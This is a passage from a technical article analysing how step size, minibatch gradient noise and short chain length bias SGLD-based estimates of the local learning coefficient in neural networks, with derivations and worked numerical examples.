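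The whole run diverges if the curvature in even one direction is above the limit. At nβ = 72,000, the limit is about 111 for ε = 5×10⁻⁷ and about 2,800 for ε = 2×10⁻⁸. This limit is probably why Lau and colleagues needed smaller steps for larger networks, since the largest curvature can easily be higher in a larger network. A preconditioned sampler can reduce this problem by making εκ more even across directions.

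The errors from the spring and the step size can also cancel. If the spring supplies a quarter of the stiffness and εκ = 1, localisation multiplies the contribution by 3/4 and the step size multiplies it by 4/3. The direction then contributes exactly ½, although both settings distort it. Raising γ does not avoid the problem, because γ is part of κ, so a stiffer spring requires smaller steps.

### The chain samples a modified landscape

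Write the tempered posterior as exp(−S), with S(w) = nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². Physicists call S the action. In 1985 Batrouni and colleagues applied Langevin sampling to lattice field theory, which simulates quantum fields on a grid of points. They treated the step-size error as a change in the action. To first order in ε, the chain samples from exp(−S̃), where the effective action is

S̃ = S + (ε/4)·ΔS − (ε/8)·‖∇S‖²

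and ΔS is the sum of the second derivatives of S over all directions. For a quadratic direction ΔS is a constant and has no effect. The gradient term lowers the stiffness from κ to κ(1 − εκ/4), which reproduces the variance formula exactly. A chain with a finite step is therefore a perfect sampler of a slightly softer landscape.

A systematic distortion might carry information. For quadratic directions, expanding the formula for small ε gives

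λ_stat − λ_post ≈ (εnβ/8)·Σh

where the sum runs over all curvatures. Someone who estimates at several small step sizes and plots the results against ε should therefore see a straight line, and could read the sum of the curvatures from its slope. This is a real property of the network. But it measures sharpness, which λ is designed to ignore, and multiplying the Hessian by random vectors estimates it more directly.

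The intercept of this line is more useful because it removes the step-size error, but only if every direction that matters is far below the stability limit. With εκ = 0.1 and 0.05, a quadratic direction contributes 0.5128 and 0.5063, and a straight line through these values has an intercept of 0.4998 at ε = 0. With εκ = 3 and 1.5, the contributions are 2 and 0.8, and the intercept is −0.4.

In a degenerate direction the relation between slope and curvature changes. The curvature of w⁴ grows with distance from the minimum, so the relevant quantity is the average stiffness, meaning the second derivative of S averaged over the posterior. For any loss of the form w^(2k) with no spring, the effective action gives a first-order excess of

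λ · ε · (average stiffness)/4

A w⁴ direction, with λ = 1/4, thus adds half as much bias as a quadratic direction with the same average stiffness. The same slope could come from one quadratic direction or from two quartic ones. Interpreting the slope would require knowing how degenerate the directions are, which is what the estimate was supposed to measure.

The effective action also changes the degeneracy. For S = nβw⁴, the term (ε/4)ΔS equals 3εnβw², so the minimum that the chain samples has positive curvature and is no longer degenerate. The curvature appears because each step ends by adding Gaussian noise of variance ε, which blurs features narrower than about √ε.

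The step size ε sets a length scale by changing the landscape being sampled, whereas the temperature sets one through nβ, which selects a loss level in the true landscape. At nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the artificial curvature matters only within about 0.0005 of the minimum, and typical samples lie about 0.04 away. The total overcount for w⁴ at these settings is about 0.003 per cent, compared with 0.18 per cent for a quadratic direction of curvature 1. Near the minimum, a degenerate direction can therefore be easier to sample accurately than a stiff quadratic one.

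### Gradients that grow too fast

The same direction causes a more serious problem far from the minimum. For w⁴, the gradient term in the effective action S̃ is proportional to −w⁶, which outweighs w⁴ when |w| is large. S̃ then decreases without bound, so exp(−S̃) cannot be a probability distribution.

The chain itself can fail in the same way. For the target exp(−w⁴) with ε = 0.1, the gradient part of each step moves w to w(1 − 0.2w²). Starting from w = 4, successive gradient steps land near −8.8, 127 and −414,000. A point that far out is extremely improbable under the target, but the injected Gaussian noise can reach any distance, so a chain that runs forever will eventually get there. Reducing ε moves the unstable region outwards, to |w| > 1/√ε, but does not remove it. In a quadratic direction, any step size below 4/κ is stable at every distance.

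This density is a known counterexample. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, take it from a 2002 paper by Mattingly and colleagues, who tied the convergence of such chains to a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Hitchcock and Hoogland trace the problem back to 1996, when Roberts and Tweedie showed that the unadjusted algorithm fails for a class of distributions whose logarithm is a polynomial with degenerate critical points.

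*Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method* (Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, 2009) gives the strongest negative result. Euler's method follows a random process in fixed steps, as the Langevin algorithm does. The paper shows that when the gradient grows faster than linearly, the average error over a fixed stretch of time goes to infinity as the steps get smaller, instead of vanishing.

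For w⁴, a path that strays far enough from the minimum roughly cubes its distance at every step. Smaller steps make such a path less likely but give it more steps in which to grow, and the growth outweighs the lower probability. As the step size shrinks, nearly every path follows the exact process more closely, but a vanishingly small share of paths dominates the average. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for the expected value of the LLC estimate, but it does not predict that a typical run will fail.

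Hitchcock and Hoogland connect this fast growth with degeneracy. The two go together in polynomial models, but steepness far from the minimum, rather than flatness at it, makes a chain diverge. For example, the loss w⁴/(w² + 0.01) is as degenerate at zero as w⁴ but grows only quadratically further out, so its curvature is bounded and a chain with small enough steps never diverges.

Deep linear networks have both. An N-layer network multiplies N weight matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum of terms with one weight from every layer. The loss squares the error, so it has degree 2N in the weights. The leading terms could cancel only for exceptional datasets, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that such datasets have probability zero when the inputs come from a continuous distribution. The gradient therefore has degree 2N − 1, so it is linear for one layer and cubic for two.

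That growth breaks both of the assumptions on which most convergence proofs rely:

- **A global Lipschitz condition.** There must be a constant α such that moving the weights by any distance changes the gradient of S by at most α times that distance. This puts a ceiling on the curvature everywhere. The curvature of a deep linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N − 2, which has no ceiling once N is 2 or more.
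- **A Lyapunov condition.** A Lyapunov function V plays the role of an energy that tends to fall whenever the chain is far out, which brings the chain back. The usual version requires V to have bounded second derivatives and to satisfy ‖∇V‖² + ‖∇S‖² ≤ C·V for some constant C. Bounded second derivatives mean that V grows at most as the square of the distance. In a deep linear network, ‖∇S‖² grows as the distance to the power 4N − 2, and this fits under V only if N = 1.

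The standard proofs cover deep linear networks only when they have one layer. This is also the only case in which the minimum is nondegenerate, so the LLC is not needed there.

Tamed versions of the algorithm prevent the divergence by limiting the length of the gradient step, so that a distant chain cannot overshoot without bound. An accept-reject test after each step would remove the step-size bias altogether, but it requires computing the loss on the full dataset every time.

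### What theory gives under stronger assumptions

If the gradient does grow slowly enough, the theory is much more reassuring. Vollmer and colleagues derive an expansion of the long-run bias in powers of the step size, and with full gradients the leading term is proportional to ε. For a run of K steps, they also bound the mean squared error by a constant times

ε² + 1/(Kε)

The ε² term comes from the bias and the 1/(Kε) term from random scatter. Smaller steps reduce the bias but make the chain explore more slowly, which increases the scatter. The typical error is smallest when ε ∝ K^(−1/3). It then shrinks as K^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

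The alternative is to reduce the step size during the run. Teh and colleagues prove that averages weighted by step size converge to the exact posterior values if the steps shrink to zero slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The best schedule reduces the step as m^(−1/3), where m is the number of steps taken so far, and the error falls at that rate. Ordinary Monte Carlo error falls faster, as m^(−1/2). Teh and colleagues attribute the difference to the shrinking steps, not to the minibatches.

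On this schedule, the step would be about 37 times smaller after 50,000 updates than at the start. That removes a lot of bias, but Vollmer and colleagues found that a well-chosen fixed step is just as efficient, up to a constant factor. LLC estimation therefore loses little in principle by using fixed steps. However, no one knows the right step size in advance, and the proofs for shrinking steps need the Lyapunov condition.

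Two papers from 2026 bound the error of the whole distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move samples of one distribution to turn them into samples of the other. Pedrotti and Whalley (2026), in *Wasserstein mixing time of the unadjusted Langevin algorithm*, assume that the curvature of S lies between κ_min > 0 and κ_max in every direction and at every point. If εκ_max is at most 2, the distance between the chain's stationary distribution and the target is at most

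3ε · κ_max · √(d/κ_min)

where d is the number of weights. Earlier proofs either gave only √ε or needed further assumptions about third derivatives. The variance formula for Gaussian targets shows that the dependence on ε and d is the best possible. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, keep the order ε for minibatch gradients, provided that the gradient noise has a finite fourth moment.

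Even where they apply, these bounds give little information about the size of the error in an LLC estimate. For a quadratic loss with curvatures from 0 to 1, nβ = 72,000, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, κ_min is 1, because only the spring supplies stiffness in the flattest directions, and κ_max is about 72,000. The bound then allows a root-mean-square shift of 0.022 per direction. But the posterior's standard deviation in the stiffest direction is only 0.0037, and the exact formula shows that the finite step widens it by less than 0.1 per cent. The bound is loose because it combines the stiffest direction with the flattest, and these differ hugely in stiffness in degenerate networks.

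The assumption that curvature is positive everywhere is another obstacle. For a loss such as w⁴, the spring keeps the curvature above a positive minimum, but the curvature has no maximum. For the crossing valleys of a²b², the curvature is negative in some directions away from the axes, and a spring of fixed stiffness cannot offset this at every distance.

A network with millions of weights does not necessarily need extremely small steps, even though the Wasserstein bound grows as √d. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) show in *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* that when each coordinate interacts with few others, the bias in any single coordinate hardly depends on d. The LLC estimate adds up the errors of all directions, so its absolute bias can still grow with the network. But λ usually grows too, so the relative error need not grow.

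*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists the step-size bias of the LLC estimator as an open problem. It notes that a constant step size changes the limiting distribution even under strong convexity, so the estimator is probably biased by an amount that depends on ε. It asks, "Can this bias be quantified?" It also asks how much of the results for shrinking steps still holds when their assumptions fail.

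For quadratic directions and full gradients, the variance formula answers the first question exactly. More generally, the effective action gives a leading term:

λ_stat − λ_post ≈ ε · Cov( nβL_n , ‖∇S‖²/8 − ΔS/4 )

where Cov is the covariance under the tempered posterior. In principle one could estimate this from the samples. But the formula assumes that the chain has a stationary distribution close to the posterior, and for a deep linear network with two or more layers it may have none. A proof for such networks would have to be local, as Hitchcock and Hoogland propose. It would need to bound the bias while the chain stays near w*, where the curvature is limited, and also bound the chance that the chain leaves that region before the run ends.

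## What minibatch gradient noise does to the estimate

The finite-step error arises even with gradients computed on the full dataset. In practice, SGLD computes each gradient on a minibatch of m examples. The minibatch gradient deviates randomly from the full gradient, and the size of this gradient noise depends on the data.

### Gradient noise as extra heat

Take again a direction with curvature h and total stiffness κ = nβh + γ. Let C be the variance of the gradient along this direction from one training example to the next. A batch average then has variance C/m, and one step becomes

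w′ = (1 − εκ/2)·w + √ε·η − (ε/2)·nβ·ζ

where ζ has mean zero and variance C/m. The injected noise adds ε to the variance at each step, and the minibatch adds ε²(nβ)²C/(4m). The ratio of the second to the first is

r = ε(nβ)²C/(4m)

and the stationary variance is

v = (1 + r)/(κ(1 − εκ/4))

The factor 1 − εκ/4 is the finite-step error. Gradient noise multiplies both the variance and the direction's contribution to the LLC estimate by 1 + r. With small steps, a noiseless chain run at nβ/(1 + r) and γ/(1 + r) would have the same variance, so gradient noise acts like a higher temperature. But the estimator still multiplies the average loss by the nominal nβ, so the contribution is too large.

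The table gives an example with two quadratic directions, nβ = 10,000, ε = 4×10⁻⁶ and no spring. It omits the finite-step factor, which adds at most 1 per cent here.

| Direction | Batch size | r | Effective nβ | Contribution (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1, C = 1 | 10 | 10 | 909 | 5.5 |
| h = 1, C = 1 | 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| h = 0.01, C = 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 9,091 | 0.55 |
| h = 0.01, C = 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 9,901 | 0.505 |

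The correct total is 1. The estimate is 6.05 with batches of 10 and 1.505 with batches of 100, and nearly all of the excess comes from the stiff direction. Because r is proportional to 1/m, a straight line through the two estimates plotted against 1/m has an intercept of exactly 1.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived this overestimate by treating the chain as a continuous process near a quadratic minimum, with Gaussian gradient noise of constant size. They concluded that SGLD with a constant step generally overestimates the posterior covariance. (The paper prints the coefficient of the noise term as εN/(2S), for N examples and batches of S, but its own update rule gives εN²/(4S), which agrees with r at β = 1.)

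The formula depends on ε and m only through ε/m, so a step ten times smaller should help about as much as a batch ten times larger. An experiment in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) provides a test. It measured the KL divergence between SGLD samples and the exactly known posterior of a linear regression with 1,000 examples and 20 weights. With a starting step of 10⁻³, the divergence was 19.9 for batches of 8, 0.84 for 64, 0.32 for 128 and 0.06 for the full dataset. With a starting step of 10⁻⁴ and batches of 8, it was 0.48, which is between the values for 64 and 128, as the formula predicts.

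### Why stiff directions get hotter

In the example C was equal to h. This is what theory predicts for a well-fitted model, and *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives the short derivation. The probabilities p(y|x, w) that a model assigns to the possible outputs y add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the second derivative of their sum is zero. Written out along one direction, this means that

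E[ (∂ log p)² ] = E[ −∂² log p ]

where the average is over outputs drawn from the model itself. If the loss is −log p and the model's predictions match the data, the left side is the variance of the per-example gradient and the right side is the curvature. So C = h.

With a negligible spring, gradient noise adds nβ/m times as much to a direction's contribution to λ_stat as the finite step does, to first order. At Hitchcock and Hoogland's settings for deep linear networks (nβ about 72,000, m = 500), this ratio is 144. With ε = 10⁻⁷, gradient noise inflates the contribution of a direction with C = h = 1 by 26 per cent, while the finite step inflates it by 0.18 per cent. For the billion-parameter transformer runs, with nβ = 1.77 and m = 8, the ratio is 0.22.

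Gradient noise raises the effective temperature much less in degenerate directions. Suppose the model predicts y = w²x, the true weight is zero, and the inputs and outputs both have variance 1. The loss rises as ½w⁴, and the gradient noise is C ≈ 4w², which vanishes at the minimum. With the same deep linear network settings, gradient noise raises this direction's contribution by only 0.2 per cent, so minibatches give sharp directions more weight in the estimate.

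The relation C = h fails in several common situations. With a squared-error loss, it becomes C = σ²h, where σ² is the variance of the errors. If the network fits every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at w*, so C is zero there however large the curvature. If the model cannot represent the data, C and h may differ considerably.

*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) measured how C depends on h by fitting a power law in small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For squared error, the exponent was 1 near the minimum. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it rose well above 1 during training, so the stiffest directions are even noisier than C = h implies. In a deeper network, the layers taken together did not follow a single power law.

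### Several temperatures in one chain

Since C varies between directions, a single chain samples different directions at different temperatures. In practice, this is a poor substitute for probing several loss scales with a deliberate temperature sweep, even though a sweep needs a separate run for each value of nβ.

The wrong multiplier obscures most of the information that the extra heat could provide. For the one-weight loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the exact average of nβ times the loss is 0.49 at nβ = 10⁶ and 0.37 at nβ = 10⁴. If constant gradient noise with r = 99 heats a chain from the first temperature to the second, the estimator returns 37 instead of 0.37 because it still multiplies by 10⁶. Recovering 0.37 requires knowing r. With many directions, the correction requires knowing r for each one, but the estimator returns only the sum of their contributions.

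The excess does contain information about the network. For quadratic directions with small steps and no spring it is

(ε(nβ)²/(8m)) · ΣC

where the sum is the total variance of the per-example gradients. But anyone who wants this quantity can calculate it from gradients at w*, without running a chain.

The data and the batch size determine these temperatures. Users of LLC estimates rarely measure them, though doing so is not especially hard. Mandt and colleagues keep a running average of the squared difference between the gradient of one example and that of its whole batch. Tracking only the variance for each weight requires computation proportional to the number of weights.

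Individual directions may not even have well-defined temperatures. If the noise is correlated across directions of different curvature, the chain circulates around the minimum instead of settling into equilibrium, and no tempered posterior describes it. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measured this circulation in SGLD by the chain's entropy production rate. The rate was largest for small batches and negligible for sufficiently large ones.

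A sweep over batch sizes m would be more informative than a single noisy chain. If the estimate is linear in 1/m, the intercept gives its value without gradient noise. If it is not linear, the landscape may have changed shape between the temperatures, but the noise may also have changed as the chain moved further out. Varying nβ with large batches avoids this ambiguity.

### When gradient noise takes over

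The problem can grow with the dataset. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied the common practice of setting the step size in proportion to 1/n while keeping the batch size fixed. At β = 1, r then grows in proportion to n, and the injected noise eventually becomes negligible. The true posterior variance shrinks as 1/n, but the variance of the SGLD chain levels off at a constant. They proved that for smooth, strongly convex losses the chain's distribution approaches that of plain stochastic gradient descent, which injects no noise. For a one-dimensional Bayesian linear regression, they also proved that the chain's distribution stays a fixed distance from the posterior.

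Their simulations used logistic regression with two weights and between 100 and 100,000 examples. The distance between the chain's average position and the best-fitting weights fell as 1/n with full gradients, but levelled off with SGLD and stochastic gradient descent. To avoid this, ε/m must shrink as 1/n², through smaller steps, larger batches or both.

The LLC convention β = 1/log n slows the growth of r only slightly, to n/(log n)². Low nβ protects many recent language model runs from gradient noise. At the settings for a single attention head in the billion-parameter transformer work (ε = 2.5×10⁻⁵), C would have to exceed 4,000 to raise the temperature in a direction by even 1 per cent. Runs near Watanabe's temperature have the best theoretical justification but are the most exposed to gradient noise.

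### Removing the noise or compensating for it

Brosse and colleagues recommend a control variate, a quantity with a known average that has nearly the same random error as the one of interest. Here it is the gradient of the same minibatch at w*. The corrected gradient is

∇L_m(w) − ∇L_m(w*) + ∇L_n(w*)

where the last term takes one pass over the full dataset and is zero at an exact minimum. The noise common to both minibatch gradients cancels, leaving only the noise from differences in curvature between examples. In the stiff direction of the table, with batches of 10 and Gaussian inputs as in linear regression, the excess variance falls from 1,000 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

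This method suits LLC estimation unusually well, because w* is known in advance and the chain is supposed to stay near it. It needs a second gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the computation, but doubling the batch size instead would only halve r. However, the proofs assume strong convexity, and if the chain moves far from w*, the two gradients may no longer share much noise.

Another approach keeps the gradient noise and reduces the injected noise to compensate. In *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches*, Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026) periodically measure the minibatch variance for each weight and subtract it from the noise they inject. They use Langevin dynamics with momentum, which gives every weight an artificial mass. If minibatches supply too large a share of a weight's noise, the algorithm increases that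 weight's mass, which slows it down. In their validation runs the share was 3 per cent.

They compared this method with hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses full gradients and an accept-reject test, on a network with 11,160 weights. The average loss, weight norm and training error agreed to about 2 per cent. But the LLC depends only on the rise in loss above L(w*), so if this rise is a tenth of the total loss, a 2 per cent error in the total is a 20 per cent error in the LLC. On a network with a million weights, a common preconditioned version of SGLD gave a squared weight norm about 30 per cent higher than the controlled method. Hybrid Monte Carlo barely moved from its starting point at that size, so there was no exact reference for checking which was right.

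*Large-scale Uncertainty Quantification for Latent Variable Models* (Wang and Huggins, 2026) describes a matrix version of the same idea, taken from earlier work by Negrea and colleagues. Preconditioning with the inverse of the gradient-noise covariance makes r equal in every direction. A single adjustment to the injected noise then restores the correct posterior covariance, at least in the limit of a large dataset.

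These formulas assume small steps and constant noise, but larger batches usually come with larger steps. In *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026) therefore solve for the covariance of the discrete chain and account for how gradient noise changes with position. They compared their tuning with continuous-time tuning on a simulated regression with outliers, using stochastic gradient descent as the sampler so that all the noise came from minibatches. When they raised the batch size from 16 to 500, the covariance error rose from 0.67 to 0.98 with continuous-time tuning and stayed at about 0.67 with theirs.

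LLC users cannot simply adopt this tuning, because its target is the "sandwich" covariance, which includes the gradient noise and describes how the fitted weights would vary across fresh datasets. When the model is misspecified, this differs from the posterior covariance, and the LLC formula would return half the sum of C/h over the directions (if the two matrices align) instead of half the number of directions. The method also stores matrices with an entry for every pair of weights, and the neural network in the experiments had hidden layers of just two and three units.

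### Noise in the measured loss

Minibatches also affect the estimate in a way that has nothing to do with where the chain goes, because the recorded losses are themselves minibatch losses. As long as the code draws each batch independently of the current weights and records the loss before the update, the error has mean zero. If individual losses have standard deviation σ, the resulting error in the LLC after T recorded steps is about

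nβσ/√(mT)

For σ = 1, this error is about 46 at the deep linear network settings, where 5,000 steps remain after burn-in, and about 0.03 at the transformer settings. An error of 46 hardly matters for an LLC in the thousands, but it is more than four times an LLC of 10. Longer chains reduce this error, but not the increase in effective temperature from gradient noise.

The code typically measures the baseline L(w*) once and subtracts it from every sampled loss, so an error in the baseline shifts the estimate however long the chain runs. If the baseline comes from m₀ randomly chosen examples, the shift is about nβσ/√m₀. At nβ = 72,000, a baseline from a single batch of 500 gives a typical error of about 3,200, which can easily make the estimate negative. Chains that share a baseline also share its error, so comparing the chains won't reveal it.

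Measuring the baseline loss at w* on the full training set removes its minibatch noise. If that takes too much compute, one can evaluate each minibatch at both w and w* and average the differences. Most of the noise cancels because hard examples raise both losses, but this requires an extra forward pass per step.

Because the variance-based estimate (nβ)² Var(L) squares the loss, measuring the loss on minibatches adds a bias of (nβσ)²/m. Averaging over a longer chain makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias. In experiments on MNIST, *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses batches of 1,024 to move the chain and independently drawn batches, whose size can vary, to measure the loss. Changing the measurement batch does not affect the chain's path, so any change in the result comes from measurement noise alone.

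## What a chain measures before it has converged

Step size and gradient noise determine the estimate an infinitely long chain would give. Real chains stop after a hundred to tens of thousands of steps, when their average can still be far from λ_stat.

A chain can fail to converge because it never visits the other minima of the loss, or because it has not had time to spread out around w*. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that most research on sampling neural networks has concerned the first failure. The LLC is defined only on a neighbourhood of w*, so a chain used to estimate it does not need to visit other minima, and reaching a distant one would make the estimate wrong. But the chain does need to spread out around w*, because otherwise the excess loss never reaches its typical level.

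### How quickly each direction settles

Every chain starts at w*, so its variance starts at zero. In a quadratic direction with stiffness κ = nβh + γ, repeating the SGLD update gives the variance after t steps:

v_t = v_∞ · [ 1 − (1 − εκ/2)^(2t) ]

where v_∞ is the variance of an endless chain. With small steps, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(εκ) steps. Constant gradient noise raises v_∞ but does not change this rate.

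Chen and Murfet give these settings for Pythia-6.9B: nβ = 10, γ = 300 and 100 steps, with ε either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. The table shows how much of v_∞ a direction has reached at the last step and on average over the whole chain. The average matters because their formula for the estimator has no burn-in.

| Curvature h | ε = 10⁻⁵, last step | ε = 10⁻⁵, average | ε = 10⁻⁴, last step | ε = 10⁻⁴, average |
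|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 15% | 96% | 71% |
| 30 | 45% | 25% | over 99% | 83% |
| 300 | 96% | 71% | over 99% | 97% |

At the smaller step size, the chain stops long before it has converged in most directions. Soft directions are further from convergence than stiff ones, so the estimate gives stiff directions too much relative weight.

The spring limits how slow a direction can be. Even a flat direction has stiffness γ, so its variance settles in about 1/(εγ) steps, which is 333 for the Pythia runs at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 33 at ε = 10⁻⁴. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used only 200 steps per chain for a two-layer language model, but with ε = 0.001 and a strong spring (γ = 100 in the text, 200 in the table of settings), so the slowest direction needs 5 to 10 steps. Their chains for a smaller transformer, trained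 on linear regression, ran for 5,000 steps, though a flat direction would have settled in about 50.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different way to measure local volume, partly because SGLD-based estimators need many epochs to equilibrate. They do when the spring is weak and the steps are small. But the formula gives equilibration time in steps, not epochs, and a few dozen steps are enough if the spring is strong enough. A stronger spring also increases the localisation effect.

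Degenerate directions settle much more slowly than stiff ones. With nβ = 72,000, ε = 10⁻⁷ and a negligible spring, a quadratic direction with h = 1 takes about 140 steps to settle. For the loss w⁴, the posterior variance is 0.00126. A freely diffusing weight gains 10⁻⁷ of variance per step, so it needs roughly 13,000 steps to reach that value. A short chain therefore distorts this direction far more than the quadratic one, even though the finite step size distorts it far less.

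### From total curvature to a count of dimensions

Early in a run, neither the loss nor the spring has had time to push back, and every weight diffuses freely with variance εt. A quadratic direction then adds ½hεt to the average loss. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives the earliest rise in the estimate:

λ̂(t) ≈ ½ nβεt · Σh

The sum of the curvatures is the trace of the Hessian, so the first part of a loss trace (the recorded loss plotted against the step number) measures sharpness. Later, each direction levels off at its own time. With small steps, full gradients and a negligible spring, the whole curve is

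λ̂(t) = ½ Σ [ 1 − exp(−nβhεt) ]

By step t, each direction whose curvature h is well above 1/(nβεt) contributes ½ regardless of h, while the rest still contribute in proportion to h. The trace therefore starts as a sum of curvatures and gradually becomes a count of effective dimensions.

Stopping after t steps has nearly the same effect as adding a spring of stiffness 1/(εt). In any quadratic direction, the two contributions differ by at most about 0.1. For the Pythia runs at ε = 10⁻⁵, this extra stiffness is 1,000 at the last step, more than three times the actual γ.

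Chains that had not converged could also explain why estimates in the billion-parameter transformer study grew in proportion to nβ, which the study attributed to the prior. With plain SGLD at the study's full-model settings (ε = 5×10⁻⁶, nβ = 1.77, γ = 0.1 and 210 steps), a direction with h = 1 would reach only 0.2 per cent of its final variance, whereas an exact posterior average would include 95 per cent of that direction's full contribution to the estimate. The 0.2 per cent figure applies only to plain SGLD, because a preconditioned sampler could move much faster.

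Hoogland and colleagues' chains on a regression transformer measured more than total curvature. If they had measured only that, the estimated LLC would have followed the Hessian trace during training. Instead, from about training step 20,000 the LLC kept rising while the curvature fell, and the Hessian statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found in the LLC. This agrees with the relaxation times, which put these chains far beyond their early phase.

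A loss trace can look flat before the chain has converged. Suppose each tenfold range of curvature contains 100 directions. Each tenfold increase in chain length then adds 50 to the estimate until the directions of lowest curvature have settled. Doubling the chain length adds only 15, which is easy to miss on a noisy plot.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* discards a fixed fraction of each chain as burn-in. Its consistency result assumes that the starting error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For one quadratic direction that factor is (1 − εκ/2)², but with many directions the slowest one that still affects the loss determines the factor. Estimates based on the variance of the loss need even longer chains, because a direction's contribution to that variance depends on the square of v_t. A direction at 28 per cent of its final variance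 has therefore reached only 8 per cent of its final contribution.

### Loss traces as data

If a trace passes through several regimes, its unconverged part may contain information that the final average loses. This possibility came up in a 2025 online discussion of a method for finding structure inside networks. The method records the loss on each input at every SGLD step, treats each input's trace as a vector, and groups inputs with similar vectors. Its author suggested that the method works so well partly because SGLD is imperfect, so that a single run shows how inputs behave over a range of temperatures.

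A commenter objected that such vectors mix behaviour from before and after convergence. The order of the samples matters only before convergence, since afterwards they should be interchangeable draws from one distribution. The commenter proposed studying summaries such as the time to converge and the slope of the loss. A collaborator of the author replied that the method compares different inputs at the same sampled weights to estimate how their losses vary together over the posterior, which calls for ordinary, well-converged sampling.

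The relaxation formula partly supports the author. In a converged chain at small steps, every quadratic direction with a negligible spring has the same average excess loss, 1/(2nβ). Early on, the excess is ½hεt, so stiff directions warm up faster than soft ones. A single run passes through a range of temperatures below the nominal one, but at any step different directions are at different temperatures. Early samples therefore resemble a posterior with a stiffer spring more than a colder posterior, and they differ along the trace mainly in their distance from w*.

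The commenter's worry about mixing is also justified. Suppose two inputs depend on separate sets of 200 directions each, with similar curvatures, and w* minimises the loss on each input. After convergence, their losses are uncorrelated because the inputs share no directions. But if the chain stops while all 400 weights are still diffusing freely, both losses rise roughly in proportion to t, and the correlation between the two traces is above 0.95. Clustering could easily group the inputs because of this drift, even though they share no structure.

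For the collaborator's purpose, the early samples introduce bias and should be discarded as burn-in. Putting the samples in a vector is not a problem in itself, because shuffling the steps in the same way for both inputs leaves their correlation unchanged. The method must first subtract each trace's average, because two independent losses that both stay above their starting values have a positive average product.

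To use the information in the transient, one should average the traces of many chains at each step. The slope of the averaged curve is a sum of decaying exponentials, one for each curvature. In principle the whole distribution of curvatures can be recovered from this slope, but in practice very different distributions can produce almost the same curve.

### Chains that drop to a lower loss

Running the chain longer helps only if it stays near w*. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports early examples of chains that left. The network in that paper compresses six features into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. At many critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, the weight vectors for the features form a regular polygon. During training, the network often stays near one such arrangement for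 a while before moving suddenly to another with lower loss.

Some SGLD chains dropped in the same way, from a high-loss critical point to a lower-loss arrangement, and stayed there, which made the estimated LLC negative. Chen and colleagues used the same settings everywhere (ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps) because they could not predict which critical points a training run would visit. The estimates still ranked the critical points correctly.

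For a second set of estimates, Chen and colleagues chose the step size separately for groups of critical points with similar losses. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each point and discarded any chain with more than 5 per cent of its samples below the starting loss. The step size ranged from 5×10⁻⁷ for the points with the highest loss to 5×10⁻⁵ for the hexagon. They say that smaller steps reduce the problem, but that a chain then needs more steps.

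For the hexagon, the tuning left the product εt, which sets how far a weight can diffuse, at 0.5, the same as in the first set of runs. The smaller steps there reduced overshooting without reducing that distance. For the highest-loss points, εt was 0.005, which left the chains a hundredth of the time to escape, but also less time to settle. With nβ = 587 (β = 1/log n for the 5,000 examples), a direction needed a curvature of about 0.24 to reach half its final variance, compared with 0.0024 for the hexagon. Short chains may have contributed to the highest-loss points having the lowest estimates, between 0 and 1, but they cannot explain the ranking as a whole, since the runs with uniform settings gave the same order.

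When an estimate is negative, the user can at least tell that something is wrong. Suppose nβ = 500, the true coefficient is 7 in each of two phases, and the loss is 0.02 lower in the second. A chain that starts in the first phase and moves entirely to the second gives an estimate of 7 − 10 = −3. A chain that spends half its time in each gives 2, which looks reasonable.

A negative estimate means that the chain has found a significant volume of weights with lower loss than w*, if the baseline loss is accurate. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* concludes from this that w* is not a true minimum. That conclusion is too strong, because a chain can start at a true local minimum, cross a barrier and find lower loss on the other side. A loss trace that falls from the first steps suggests a bad starting point, while one that rises, levels off and then drops suggests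 that the chain escaped from a local minimum.

Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ as remedies. In the relaxation formula, smaller steps and shorter chains have the same effect because both reduce εt, and a larger γ has a similar effect. All three keep the chain closer to w* and move the estimate back towards total curvature.

### Starting points that are not minima

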